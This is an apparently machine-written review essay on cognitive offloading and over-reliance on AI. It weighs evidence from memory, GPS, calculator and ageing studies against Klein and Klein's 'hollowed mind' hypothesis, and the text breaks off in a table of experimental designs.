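# Cognitive offloading and over-reliance on AI answers: the evidence for a "hollowed mind"

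## What is cognitive offloading, and did earlier tools weaken memory and skill?

Cognitive offloading is the use of something outside the head, such as a note, a calculator or an AI system, to reduce the mental work of a task. A shopper with a written list, for example, does not have to remember each item. The practice is at least as old as writing, and the suspicion that it does harm is also ancient. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warns the inventor of letters that people who rely on them will stop exercising their memory.

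Generative AI, which produces text, code and answers on request, has brought the suspicion back. Someone who can get a finished answer in seconds may stop working problems out, and may eventually lose the ability to do so or never acquire it. People often conflate four claims in this worry: that people try less while an AI system is helping them, that they go on trying less once the help is gone, that they learn less from the work, and that they lose skills they already had. The first could easily be true and the last false, so each claim needs its own evidence.

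Chatbots came into wide use only at the end of 2022, so nobody has long-run evidence about them. Search engines, satellite navigation and pocket calculators are much older, and each prompted similar alarm.

### Offloading, over-reliance and automation bias

*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines the term broadly as physical action that lowers the mental demands of a task by changing the information a person has to process. Examples include tilting the head to look at a rotated picture and programming a phone to give a reminder of an appointment. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes actions that leave the world unchanged, like counting on the fingers, from actions that alter it, like writing a note. Most of the worry concerns tools of the second kind.

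Offloading often works well. According to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, setting reminders can cut people's memory errors in laboratory tasks to a tenth or less, and studies of everyday life also find strong benefits. *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology*, a review, reports that people consistently offload more when a tool responds quickly and takes few steps to use.

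Offloading is a neutral term for a behaviour, while over-reliance is a criticism. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when one's own judgment or a check would have given a better result. Suppose four friends split an $84 bill and one of them does the division on a phone. This is offloading, and the answer of $21 each is correct. If the same person mistypes the total as $840, reads out $210 and everybody pays, the group has over-relied on the phone, because they would have caught the mistake with a moment's thought.

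Automation bias, a narrower concept still, is the tendency to follow an automated aid even when other available information shows that it is wrong, as when a driver follows the navigation system past a "road closed" sign. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it in the 1990s, in research that drew on pilots and cockpit automation. They distinguished errors of commission, where a person acts on a bad prompt that other instruments contradict, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the aid raised no alarm.

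### Effort, performance and learning

Psychologists commonly explain why someone would pay $210 for a $21 dinner with dual-process theory, which Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). The theory says people handle problems in two ways. Fast thinking is automatic and effortless, and produces an answer that feels right. Slow thinking is deliberate and takes effort. It can check or overrule the fast answer, but often doesn't. The standard illustration is a puzzle from the psychologist Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but it is wrong because the bat alone would then cost $1.10. The correct answer, five cents, is easy for anyone who stops to check. Some psychologists doubt that the mind contains two distinct systems, but the distinction between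 an answer that comes to mind at once and one that someone has worked out is useful either way.

People skip slow thinking partly because they avoid mental effort when they can. Wouter Kool and colleagues showed this in 2010 by letting people draw cards from two decks. Both decks contained simple number tasks, but players had to switch between tasks more often with one of them. Players came to favour the easier deck, and many could not say why.

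Some people drift toward offloading more than others. Need for cognition, a questionnaire measure that John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced in 1982, captures how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. It reflects inclination rather than ability, so a capable person can score low.

The harm from avoiding effort may not show up straight away, because how well someone performs during practice, with whatever help is at hand, is a poor guide to learning, meaning what they retain later. In a 2006 experiment, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read short passages and then either reread them or try to recall them. The rereaders remembered more than the others after five minutes (81% against 75%) but less after a week (42% against 56%).

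Robert Bjork calls conditions that make practice harder but improve learning "desirable difficulties." Examples include recalling material instead of rereading it and spreading practice over several days. Learners gain nothing from a difficulty they cannot overcome, and plenty of other effort is wasted too. Whether a tool harms learning by removing effort therefore depends on whether the person was learning anything from that effort.

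### The Google effect

*Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011), published in *Science*, is the source of the best-known claim that a digital tool changes memory. It reports four experiments. In the most familiar one, participants typed trivia statements into a computer. The experimenters told some of them that the computer would save the statements and others that it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased later recalled more of them. In another experiment, the computer saved the statements in named folders, and participants remembered the folder better than the fact. *Google Effects on Memory* compares this to transactive memory, in which couples and teams divide up remembering so that each person needs to know only who knows what.

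In the first of the four experiments, participants answered easy or hard trivia questions, then saw words in blue or red and pressed a key for the colour. After hard questions, they were slower on words such as "Google" and "browser". The researchers took this to mean that not knowing something makes people think of the internet, and that this thought interferes with naming the colour.

This colour-naming experiment is the one that failed to replicate. Colin Camerer and colleagues reran it for the Social Sciences Replication Project, which repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* and published the results in 2018. They did not find the slowing that Sparrow and colleagues had reported, either with their first 104 participants (p = 0.26) or after enlarging the sample to 234 (p = 0.45). Sparrow objected that the replicators had repeated words, used outdated computer terms, and loaded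 participants' memory in the wrong way, with one six-digit number per block of words instead of a new number before every word.

Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a Google Stroop*, addressed all of these complaints. German participants saw each word once, with a new number each time, and the list now included "WhatsApp" and "smartphone". After hard questions, they responded to internet words in 821 milliseconds on average and to ordinary words in 825. The data from the 89 participants in the analysis were five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

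Hard questions, then, do not reliably make people think of Google. But neither replication repeated the experiments on saving and erasing, so their results do not refute the whole Google effect. Those experiments have held up better. In *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, Schooler and Storm (2021) reproduced the memory difference only when participants had first completed a practice round showing that saving worked. Without that round, they found no evidence of an effect. This makes sense if people make less effort to remember only when they trust the computer to keep the information.

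In an experiment by Megan Kelly and Evan Risko, described in *The effect of learning strategies on offloading decisions in response recall*, people spent significantly less time studying word lists that they expected to have in front of them later. If that is the main mechanism, poor recall after the list disappears reflects a decision to study less and need not mean that memory itself got worse. *Let it go*, a paper about reminders that people have come to trust, notes that suddenly withdrawing a reminder could also hurt because people may have planned to retrieve the information with its help, or because losing a reminder they expected may unsettle them.

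*Google effects on memory*, a meta-analysis by Gong and Yang (2024), does not settle how large the effect is. It covers 35 comparisons from 22 articles and reports a moderate overall effect, but the individual effects run from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations, a range so wide that the studies are unlikely to be measuring one thing. In fact, Gong and Yang combined memory tests with brain-imaging measures and people's confidence in their own intellect. They also state that the effect is stronger on phones than on computers and weaker in people who know more, but their table of possible influences on the effect tests neither claim. Individual experiments are a better guide here.

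### Faster copying, weaker memory

The most informative of these come from Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), who ran three experiments with 172 people each in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*. Participants saw twelve pictures of everyday objects in a grid on one side of a tablet and had to rebuild the arrangement on the other side. They could see only one side at a time, so they could either memorise several objects and place them in one go, or keep looking back instead of memorising them. The number of looks directly measures offloading.

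In the first experiment, half the participants had to wait two seconds each time they wanted to see the original. They looked 2.3 times per pattern, compared with 3.6 for those who could see it immediately. They also took longer, about 55 seconds per pattern instead of 49, even after the researchers subtracted the waiting time. But in an unexpected memory test afterward, they put 7.1 of the 12 objects back in the right place, compared with 5.9 for the others.

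A statistical analysis suggested that most of the waiting group's benefit came from looking fewer times, rather than from using the two-second wait to rehearse. The two groups did equally well on separate tests of working memory, the capacity to hold things in mind for a few seconds, but the waiting group had learned more of this particular material. An hour in a laboratory could hardly have changed anyone's general capacity, so the result leaves open what years of the same habit would do.

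In the third experiment, some participants could look as often as they liked, as before. Others had to offload as much as possible, because the program let them place only one object per look. Half of each group knew that a memory test was coming.

| Condition | Seconds per pattern | Objects later put back in the right place (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice, test unannounced | 43 | 4.7 |
| Free choice, test announced | 45 | 5.2 |
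| One object per look, test unannounced | 35 | 1.8 |
| One object per look, test announced | 45 | 4.2 |

Forced offloading severely impaired memory in participants who did not expect a test, but did little harm to those who did. The latter group's score for objects in the right place was statistically indistinguishable from that of the free-choice groups, though they recognised somewhat fewer of the objects. They also took ten seconds longer per pattern than the forced participants who did not expect a test, presumably because they were memorising. Grinschgl and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on whether a person is trying to learn. People can still try to learn when a tool stores the information for them, though the tool makes it easier not to.

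Offloading can even improve memory for other things. When people save one file before studying a second, they remember the second better because the first no longer gets in the way, provided that they trust the saving process. Tools can therefore free up useful attention, though people may not use it.

### Satellite navigation

Forgetting a grid of pictures is a small loss, but finding one's way is a real skill. People have been driving with satellite navigation for years, so there is evidence about long-term use that the memory experiments cannot provide.

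Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35. They estimated how many hours each person had driven with GPS, then had everyone find objects in virtual mazes with landmarks such as mountains and trees. People can solve these mazes by building a mental map, which depends on the hippocampus, a brain region central to memory. They can also memorize a string of fixed moves ("at the pyramids, go left"), which is rather like following GPS directions. Drivers with more GPS experience tended to rely less on mental maps. They also noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps afterwards.

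The correlations were weak, though, at around −0.2, which means that GPS experience accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. They also cannot show which way the influence runs. *How is GPS used?* gives the intuitive explanation that people who depend on GPS do not exercise their own navigation ability. But the correlations could also arise because people who get lost easily have more reason to buy a GPS.

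Dahmani and Bohbot had two replies to this objection. First, they followed up after three years and found that the drivers who had used GPS most in the meantime showed the steepest decline on several measures. For map drawing, the correlation was −0.52. But only 13 of the 50 drivers came back, and with so few people and so many measures, some large correlations will appear by chance. Dahmani and Bohbot themselves warn against strong conclusions. Second, they argued that heavy users were probably not compensating for a weakness, because they did not rate their own sense of direction as worse than light users did. But these ratings did not reliably track ability. In one of the two mazes they were unrelated to performance, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but then made more mistakes on the later test. Some drivers could therefore have relied on GPS because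 they were poor navigators, without knowing that they were.

In 2024, Miola, Muffato and colleagues pooled 23 studies in *GPS use and navigation ability*. People who used GPS more knew somewhat less about their surroundings (a correlation of −0.18) and rated their sense of direction lower (−0.25). There was no clear link in either direction between GPS use and wayfinding, the ability to get from one place to another. The researchers rated 69% of the studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

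All five studies in their review that asked people how much they used GPS found that heavier users knew less about their environment. Of the six experiments in which researchers gave GPS to some participants and not to others, two found that it hurt this knowledge, two that it helped and two that it made no difference. Experiments are the better test of cause, so these mixed results should lower our confidence that GPS is responsible. But an experiment lasting an afternoon can show only whether people learn a route less well while following instructions, and provides little evidence about the effects of following them for ten years.

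Age may matter as well. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* found that healthy older drivers who depended more on GPS rated their own sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective navigation tests. The authors suggest that these drivers had formed their spatial abilities before the devices became common. If so, GPS might prevent young drivers from building navigation skills even if it doesn't cause older drivers to lose theirs (deskilling). This is a guess based on one group of older drivers.

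### Calculators in the classroom

Parents and teachers who feared that pocket calculators would leave a generation unable to do arithmetic were mostly wrong. Researchers have tested that fear more thoroughly than any other in this field.

Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (1986). In every school grade but one, average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons developed better paper-and-pencil skills than pupils who did not. The exception was Grade 4 (ages nine to ten in the US), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back basic skills. Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies came to a similar conclusion. Pupils improved at both calculation and problem-solving when calculators were part of the lessons and the tests. Tests without calculators are the more important comparison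 because they show what pupils can do unaided. Results on those tests were mixed, but in no case had calculator use hindered the development of skills.

Calculators probably did so little harm because schools did not let them replace practice. Hembree and Dessart described calculators used alongside traditional teaching, in classrooms where children still learned their tables and worked sums by hand. Drivers who use GPS have no teacher making them practise with a paper map. The Grade 4 result fits this explanation, because children of that age are still learning multi-digit multiplication and division, and a calculator could easily crowd out the practice. But that result comes from one grade in one meta-analysis, and Ellington's later review found no such harm.

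### Technology use and ageing

*A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies covering 411,430 adults, with an average age of about 69 when the studies began. People who used digital technology had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment, and in studies that followed people over time, their rate of cognitive decline was 26% lower. These results are the opposite of what some commentators have predicted under the name "digital dementia", which is that relying on devices for decades wears the mind down.

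The association could arise because healthier, richer and better-educated people may use more technology. Benge and Scullin (2026), in *Does use of digital technologies help or harm*, still found it after taking account of whether each study had adjusted for socioeconomic status, health, social support and characteristics that help a brain cope with ageing. Cognitive decline could also make people give up their devices, and Benge and Scullin say that more work must test the influence in both directions. The direction is also unclear in a US cohort study, *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, in which people who stopped shopping online later lost memory for events faster. Online shopping may keep the mind active, but it seems at least as likely that people stopped because the website had begun to confuse them.

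These figures are strong evidence against the idea that using digital technology in general ruins the mind, but they are much less relevant to offloading. Video calls, online banking and learning to use a new phone all count as technology use, and some of them are demanding. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of internet use and specific patterns with cognitive function*, note that earlier meta-analyses had not made clear how different kinds of use affect cognition. Almost everyone in these studies had also finished school, and most of a career, before smartphones existed.

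### Is generative AI different?

People who worry about AI often accept most of this history but argue that it no longer applies. Earlier tools took over storage or calculation, such as remembering a phone number or doing division, but the person still had to decide when to divide and notice if the result was absurd. Generative AI can take over those parts too. Given a problem in ordinary words, it can choose a method, carry it out, explain the steps and write up the conclusion, so that the person only has to accept the answer. Christian and Reinhard Klein's idea of a "hollowed mind", a lasting dependence that comes from habitually skipping mental effort, depends heavily on this difference.

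The "hollowed mind" hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence from earlier tools can neither confirm nor refute it. Calculators did no harm where pupils kept practising the skill. If an AI system does the reasoning, people don't practise reasoning, and few schools or employers test it without AI the way a no-calculator exam tests arithmetic. However, the copying experiments suggest that people can offload a lot and still learn if they intend to.

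People have always offloaded some of their reasoning to one another, including brainstorming and problems that require someone else's competence, as Armitage and Redshaw (2024) point out in *Can you help me?*. Managers rely on analysts, for example, and patients rely on doctors. AI may differ in how easy it is to ask. Asking a colleague takes time and can be embarrassing, and the colleague may be busy or may ask what the questioner has already tried. A chatbot answers at once, at any hour, on nearly any subject. Since people offload more as tools get faster and easier to use, they could end up handing far more of their reasoning to AI than they ever handed to each other, even if every request is one they could have made to another person before AI.

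## What do "hollowed mind" and "sovereignty trap" mean?

*The extended hollowed mind* (Klein and Klein, 2025) introduced both terms to describe what could happen to people who let AI reason for them. The hollowed mind is a lasting state of dependence and weakened reasoning that comes from habitually skipping mental effort. People are led into it by the sovereignty trap, the temptation to let AI do the judging because its answers seem authoritative and take almost no effort to get.

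*Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* published *The extended hollowed mind* in December 2025 as a "Hypothesis and Theory" article. Christian Klein, who works in internal medicine at University Hospital Bonn, wrote it with Reinhard Klein, who works in computer science at the University of Bonn. They ran no experiments, but used existing research on reasoning, learning, brain development and automation to work out what AI might do to learners. They call the hollowed mind "a hypothesis about long-term change", though some later writers have treated it as more than that. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) cite the paper in support of a shift to "irreversible" dependence on AI, which Klein and Klein never tested.

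### From an easy answer to a lasting loss

Suppose a history student has to explain why the Roman Republic collapsed. Working alone, she might read two accounts that disagree and have to decide which fits the facts better. If she asks a chatbot instead, she gets a polished explanation in seconds and never has to compare them. She skips the effortful steps of reasoning because a plausible answer is already there, which Klein and Klein call a cognitive bypass.

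Klein and Klein use cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, to explain what students lose through the bypass. People can hold only a few new pieces of information in mind at once. The difficulty of the subject takes up some of that capacity, and confusing presentation wastes some more. The rest can go into "germane load", the effort of organising the material into a schema, which is a structure in long-term memory that lets someone treat a complicated idea as a single item. A student with a good schema for civil wars, for example, doesn't have to learn the Roman ones from scratch. Klein and Klein argue that a finished answer removes the germane load, so the student ends up with a good essay but hasn't built a schema.

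Cognitive load theory doesn't quite support this conclusion. One of its best-known findings, reported for algebra by Sweller and Graham Cooper in 1985, is that beginners can learn more efficiently by studying worked solutions than by solving similar problems themselves. A finished answer can therefore teach a beginner a lot if she studies it. The harm comes when she hands it in without thinking about it. Klein and Klein's case depends on the assumption that easy answers make this more likely.

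The next step is ceding judgment. In brain-imaging studies that Klein and Klein cite, the anterior cingulate cortex became more active when people's intuitive answer clashed with logic, even if they then answered incorrectly. Part of the prefrontal cortex became more active when they overruled their intuition. People who answered incorrectly had apparently noticed the conflict but not made the effort to resolve it. Klein and Klein suggest that AI makes this worse because a fluent answer may cause little sense of conflict, and someone who knows little about the subject can do little to resolve a vague doubt. So the student accepts the chatbot's explanation and gives up her role as "ultimate arbiter of truth, relevance, and purpose" in her own work.

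One essay does little damage, but she has learned less than she would have, so she is less able to check the next answer and more likely to accept it. Klein and Klein expect this cycle to gradually weaken her ability to reason without help. They think teenagers and young adults are most at risk, because the prefrontal cortex stays especially malleable until around age 20 and few people can properly weigh expert claims before late adolescence.

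They propose a way to measure each part of the chain:

| Concept | What happens | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive bypass | A person skips effortful reasoning on a given occasion | Less time on the task, less self-explanation, or weaker frontal theta, a brain rhythm linked to working memory load |
| Sovereignty trap | A person cedes judgment to the system | How often the person accepts flawed AI suggestions |
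| Hollowed mind | Dependence becomes lasting and reasoning weakens | Decline over time on unfamiliar or complex problems, without AI |

To measure the sovereignty trap, Klein and Klein also suggest planting errors in AI answers and recording how often people correct them, how long they spend checking, and the quality of the sources they consult.

### Why people fall into the trap

Klein and Klein attribute the trap to three forces: AI output is good, it is easy to get, and people avoid mental effort when they can. All three are probably necessary. People soon stop trusting a tool that gives bad answers, and they hesitate to ask an expert who takes a week to reply. Klein and Klein expect the trap to get stronger as AI improves, because it will be able to do nearly everything teachers set. They also expect it to be strongest for people low in need for cognition, since AI spares them effort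 they dislike.

They add two arguments about motivation. People tend to value what they have struggled for, so an effortless answer may seem less worth remembering. Finishing an assignment with AI can also give a student an unearned feeling of competence, in place of the satisfaction that keeps people working at hard things. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) also point to a commercial force. Companies often build AI products to maximise engagement, whereas nobody designed a calculator to keep people using it for as long as possible.

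People don't always fall into the sovereignty trap. According to Klein and Klein, people are more likely to check an AI system's answer when a mistake would have serious consequences, when they will be held accountable for it, when the system marks the answer as uncertain, or when they know enough to notice a problem. Klein and Klein therefore expect the worst effects in everyday coursework, where little depends on any one exercise, the answers look plausible and the student doesn't yet know the subject.

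High stakes may not always help, though. If the student thinks the chatbot is more likely to be right than she is, an important grade gives her more reason to copy its answer. Signals of uncertainty can help only when the chatbot is unsure about the answers it is likely to get wrong.

AI tutors such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo and OpenAI's Study Mode try to avoid the problem by leading students through the steps instead of giving answers. Klein and Klein welcome these tools but point out that a student can paste in an answer from another chatbot and look engaged without doing any of the work.

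### Using AI to do a job and using it to learn

Klein and Klein distinguish instrumental use of AI, where a person wants a particular result, from integrative use, where the aim is to build the person's own knowledge. They accept some delegation, and say their article is only about integrative use. A programmer who needs routine code fixed can reasonably let AI do it, and may get a more accurate result that way. But a student who lets AI do her programming exercises defeats their purpose. Klein and Klein used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to help structure and polish their paper, which presumably counts as instrumental use.

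The distinction makes the theory more plausible, but it is hard to apply in practice. A junior programmer and her employer both want a bug fixed, but fixing bugs is also how junior programmers become senior ones. Much of what people learn at work is a by-product of tasks they did for some other reason, so a series of sensible decisions to delegate could still leave someone without a skill she was counting on.

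The restriction to learning also leaves out an important group, people who already have the skills they hand over to AI. An experienced accountant who uses AI to write reports she could write herself is not trying to learn anything, but she could still lose the skill. Most of Klein and Klein's arguments, including those about schemas and adolescent brains, concern skill formation, which means building an ability one does not yet have. But when they describe the end of the chain, they write of "skill decay" and of an underlying capacity that degrades, which is deskilling. A student who never learned to construct an argument and a lawyer who has forgotten how may do equally badly on a test, but for different reasons, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

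Klein and Klein propose that education should aim for a "fortified mind" rather than a hollowed one. A fortified mind has three parts: well-organised knowledge of a subject (not isolated facts, which anyone can look up), the habit of monitoring one's own thinking, and a willingness to think hard. It is supposed to make "cognitive sovereignty" possible, which means that people set their own goals when using AI, check what it produces and overrule it when necessary. A few months earlier, *The Memory Wars* (2025) had used the same phrase more broadly, for the ability of individuals, groups and nations to keep thinking for themselves.

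Klein and Klein say that someone keeps her cognitive sovereignty when a good argument changes her mind, whether it came from a person or a machine. She loses it if she accepts the conclusion uncritically or could not reconstruct the reasons for it. This is a demanding standard, since few patients could reconstruct the reasons for their prescriptions, yet most are right to take the medicine. Klein and Klein allow for "calibrated sovereignty", in which people may rely on tools and on each other as long as they can still inspect and revise the reasoning, but even this would rule out a good deal of sensible trust in experts.

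If a fortified mind includes knowing when to check an AI answer and being willing to check it, then people with fortified minds escape the trap by definition. To test whether knowledge protects people, researchers would have to measure it separately, before anyone sees an AI answer.

### Under-engagement or lost ability?

Klein and Klein define the hollowed mind in more than one way. The highlights at the top of their paper call it "a risk state of cognitive under-engagement", while the typology near the end calls it a "long-term, stable cognitive state" with a reduced capacity for deep reasoning. A student who uses a chatbot to get through one homework assignment with little thought, but could still do well without it later that week, would fit only the first definition.

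The two definitions need very different evidence. An hour-long experiment can detect under-engagement, but to show a lasting loss, researchers would have to follow people for months or years and test them without AI. Under-engagement in a short experiment doesn't prove a hollowed mind in the second sense, because most of the causal steps between the two remain untested.

The paper's conclusion defines the hollowed mind in a third way, as a state where people mistake access to information for genuine ability. The history student could make this mistake about her knowledge of Rome without having become any worse at reasoning, and a person who depends on AI for everything could be well aware of it and so not make the mistake. To test this version, researchers would compare what people think they can do alone with what they can actually do.

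Margondai and colleagues distinguish the short term from the long term more clearly. In their theory, "state bandwidth" is how far someone is actively making decisions at a given moment, which changes over minutes or hours. "Structural capacity" is the underlying skill, which people build through practice and lose through disuse over weeks to years. Turning off the chatbot and concentrating can restore state bandwidth, but rebuilding lost structural capacity takes practice. Klein and Klein's typology implies a similar split, in which the bypass and the trap are short-term processes and the hollowed mind is their long-term result. The theory makes most sense with the typology's definition, and the highlights are best read as a loose summary of it.

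### Deference or saved effort?

Klein and Klein's main measure of the sovereignty trap is the rate at which people accept flawed suggestions. It would give the same score to three students who accept, for different reasons, a chatbot's false statement that Julius Caesar was the first Roman emperor. One believes the chatbot knows more history than she does. Another suspects it might be wrong but can't be bothered to look it up. The third has never heard of Augustus and sees no reason to check.

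Only the first of these students has deferred to authority, which is what the name "sovereignty trap" implies. Klein and Klein's explanation also covers the second student, because it includes the desire to avoid effort. But the students need different help. A warning that chatbots make mistakes could help the first, who trusts too much, but the second already knows that. She might respond to a link that makes checking easier, or to a penalty for errors. The last student needs to learn some Roman history. Shaw and Nave's term "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI answer with little or no scrutiny, also describes what people do without establishing why.

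Trusting students and lazy ones both check only briefly, so timing their checks does not fully separate deference from avoiding effort. A better test would change one cause at a time. Researchers could show everyone the same wrong answer but tell some people it came from an advanced AI system and others that it came from a classmate. If people accepted it more often from the AI, with equally easy access to a textbook, that would be evidence of deference. To measure the effect of effort, researchers could then keep the source the same and vary how long it takes to open the textbook.

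Xu and colleagues propose using a statistical approach called a drift diffusion model. It treats a decision as a running tally of noisy evidence that stops when it reaches one of two thresholds, here "accept" and "reject". Someone who already trusts AI starts close to "accept" and needs little evidence to reach it. Someone who is neutral but barely reads the answer starts in the middle and gathers little useful evidence, so the tally moves mostly at random until it reaches a threshold. These two people might accept equally many wrong answers, but the timing of their decisions would differ. The model uses both timing and choices to estimate the starting point and the flow of evidence separately. This is only a proposal so far, and even if it works, a starting point close to "accept" could reflect either respect for the system or a habit of clicking "OK".

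### "Use it or lose it"

Klein and Klein's most alarming claim is that heavy reliance on AI could leave the prefrontal networks behind critical thinking under-trained, because neural circuits become less efficient when people under-use them. The general principle is sound, but they infer that it applies to AI. One of the two sources they cite for "use it or lose it" is a 2004 review of brain plasticity and memory, published almost two decades before ChatGPT.

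The conclusion follows from the principle only if AI use substantially reduces activity in these networks, the reduction lasts long enough to weaken them, and other activities don't make up for it. Klein and Klein have some preliminary evidence for the first condition, including a study of essay writing that described its result as "cognitive debt", but they acknowledge that lower brain activity might also reflect greater efficiency. They have no direct evidence for the other two. A student who stops writing her own essays may still argue with her friends, plan a holiday or play chess, all of which involve the prefrontal cortex.

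*Outsourcing cognition*, another paper on the psychological costs of AI, makes the same leap with less caution, stating that skipping mental steps can cause people to lose neural pathways. By contrast, Margondai and colleagues cite research showing that part of the hippocampus grew in London taxi drivers as they learned the city's streets, but acknowledge that growth from practice is only indirect evidence of what disuse does.

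Klein and Klein need this argument about the brain mainly for their broader idea that AI could damage critical thinking in general, which is the least supported part of their theory. Psychologists have long known that people get worse at skills they stop practising, and that would be enough to justify concern about particular skills such as writing or diagnosis.

### Is the tool part of the mind?

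One philosophical objection to the framework comes from Clark and Chalmers (1998), who argued in *The extended mind* that when something outside the head does a job we would call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the person's thinking. Tetris players, for example, can rotate a falling piece in their imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. They often press the button to find out whether the piece will fit, and Clark and Chalmers count that button press as part of the player's thinking.

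Their most famous example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook to record whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to go to the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. On this view, Otto's mind is not hollow, because the notebook is part of it, and taking the notebook away would be like removing part of his brain.

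The objection to Klein and Klein is that reasoning well with a chatbot still counts as reasoning well, so testing someone without it is as unfair as testing Otto without his notebook. *AI as IA* (2025) considers a version of this argument for moral decisions, in which a man whose AI adviser does his ethical reasoning still reasons authentically because the device has become part of his mind. Klein and Klein cite Clark's *Extending minds with generative AI* (2025), among other works, for the idea of AI as a "cognitive extender".

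But Clark and Chalmers did not count every useful tool as part of the mind. Otto almost always consults his notebook when it is relevant, can get at the information easily and automatically believes what he reads. He also wrote down each entry because he had consciously accepted it, although Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this condition is necessary. They thought the internet would usually fail such tests unless the person was unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting.

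*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that a chatbot used well fails the condition of automatic belief, because people should not automatically believe what it tells them. Such a model is "consulted, not extended". People who do believe everything it tells them come closer to Otto, but Klein and Klein would describe them as caught in the sovereignty trap. This reply depends on how reliable AI is, however. Few people double-check a pocket calculator, and if AI were equally dependable, believing it automatically would be reasonable.

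Klein and Klein accept that AI can extend the mind when someone just wants a job done, but argue that learning is different because its purpose is to build knowledge inside the learner's head. This is true almost by definition, and it doesn't explain which knowledge is still worth having in one's head. They also argue that people need expertise to direct AI and catch its mistakes, and cite evidence that AI levels novices while amplifying experts. That is a better argument, but it holds only if human checking improves the result. Someone who makes more mistakes than the system she is checking could easily make things worse by overruling it.

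Even if minds can extend into tools, the worry remains. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, take an extended cognition perspective and still argue that generative AI risks making students less mentally active. Clark and Chalmers conceded that the abilities people carry everywhere are "of interest in [their] own right". A chatbot may be unavailable during an exam, a job interview or a power cut, and a person's unaided ability then matters a great deal.

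On the other hand, Clark and Chalmers suggested that a child's brain may develop to complement the tools around it. A teenager who grew up with AI could then do poorly without it but very well with it. Klein and Klein would see this as damage, while a defender of the extended mind might call it adaptation. They could agree on every test score and still disagree about how much the scores without AI matter.

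*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) treats whether someone is extending their mind or becoming harmfully dependent as an empirical question, and says that users are often uniquely placed to provide the evidence. But if relying on AI leads people to mistake access to answers for their own ability, as Klein and Klein suggest, the most dependent users may be the worst judges of their own dependence.

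### What would count against the theory?

The most direct test would be to randomly assign some students to use an AI system that gives answers and others to work without one for at least a school year, then test everyone on unfamiliar problems without AI. If the AI group had put in much less effort but did just as well, the claim that the bypass leads to a hollowed mind would be wrong, at least over that period. If the AI group did worse but caught up after a couple of weeks of practice, the loss would hardly be "stable". Margondai and colleagues note that people generally relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it, but this doesn't help someone who needs the skill immediately, such as a pilot in an emergency.

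Klein and Klein blame skipped effort, so the students who skipped the most should lose the most. A lower score alone would not prove this mechanism. If students who had worked hard alongside the AI lost just as much, something else would have to explain the loss. It would count against the sovereignty trap if people caught as many planted errors in instant, confident answers as in slow, hesitant ones, or if raising the stakes and teaching them the subject made no difference to how many they caught.

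Defenders of the theory could explain such results away by saying that the participants were too fond of thinking, knew too much already, were using AI to get a job done, or hadn't used it for long enough. Klein and Klein never say how much use should produce a measurable loss. They also ask whether the brain might "adaptively reallocate its resources" instead of losing skills, but they don't say what results would show that it had. Researchers would need to settle these points before collecting data.

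Margondai and colleagues do make such a prediction. They expect people's unaided performance to hold up for a while as they delegate more to AI, then drop sharply past a threshold. A steady decline would prove them wrong. They add that researchers would have to analyse each person separately, because sudden drops at different times can average out to a smooth line.

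## How can an experiment tell reduced effort from reduced ability?

Suppose a student who has used a chatbot for her maths homework all term gets 8 out of 20 on a test without it. She may know how to do the questions but not have tried, she may never have learned how, or she may have known in September and forgotten since. Her score is the same in all three cases. She has lost a skill only if she has forgotten how to do the questions, and offering her $20 to do well would help only if she hadn't tried.

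A fall in her score when the AI is taken away may also show only that she is missing a useful tool, as Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*. If she got 19 with the chatbot and 8 without it, the 11-mark drop doesn't necessarily mean she has lost any skill, because she might have got 8 before she ever used one. To know how the chatbot affected her, researchers would need to know how she would be doing now if she had worked without it. They can't observe that, so they use a control group.

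The four claims about AI and thinking need different measurements and different comparisons:

| Claim | What to measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People try less while using AI | Checking and independent work while the AI is there | People doing the same task without AI |
| They try less afterwards | Willingness to work on hard problems once the AI has gone | Equally able people who never had AI |
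| They learn less (weaker skill formation) | Ability after a period of practice | People who practised without AI |
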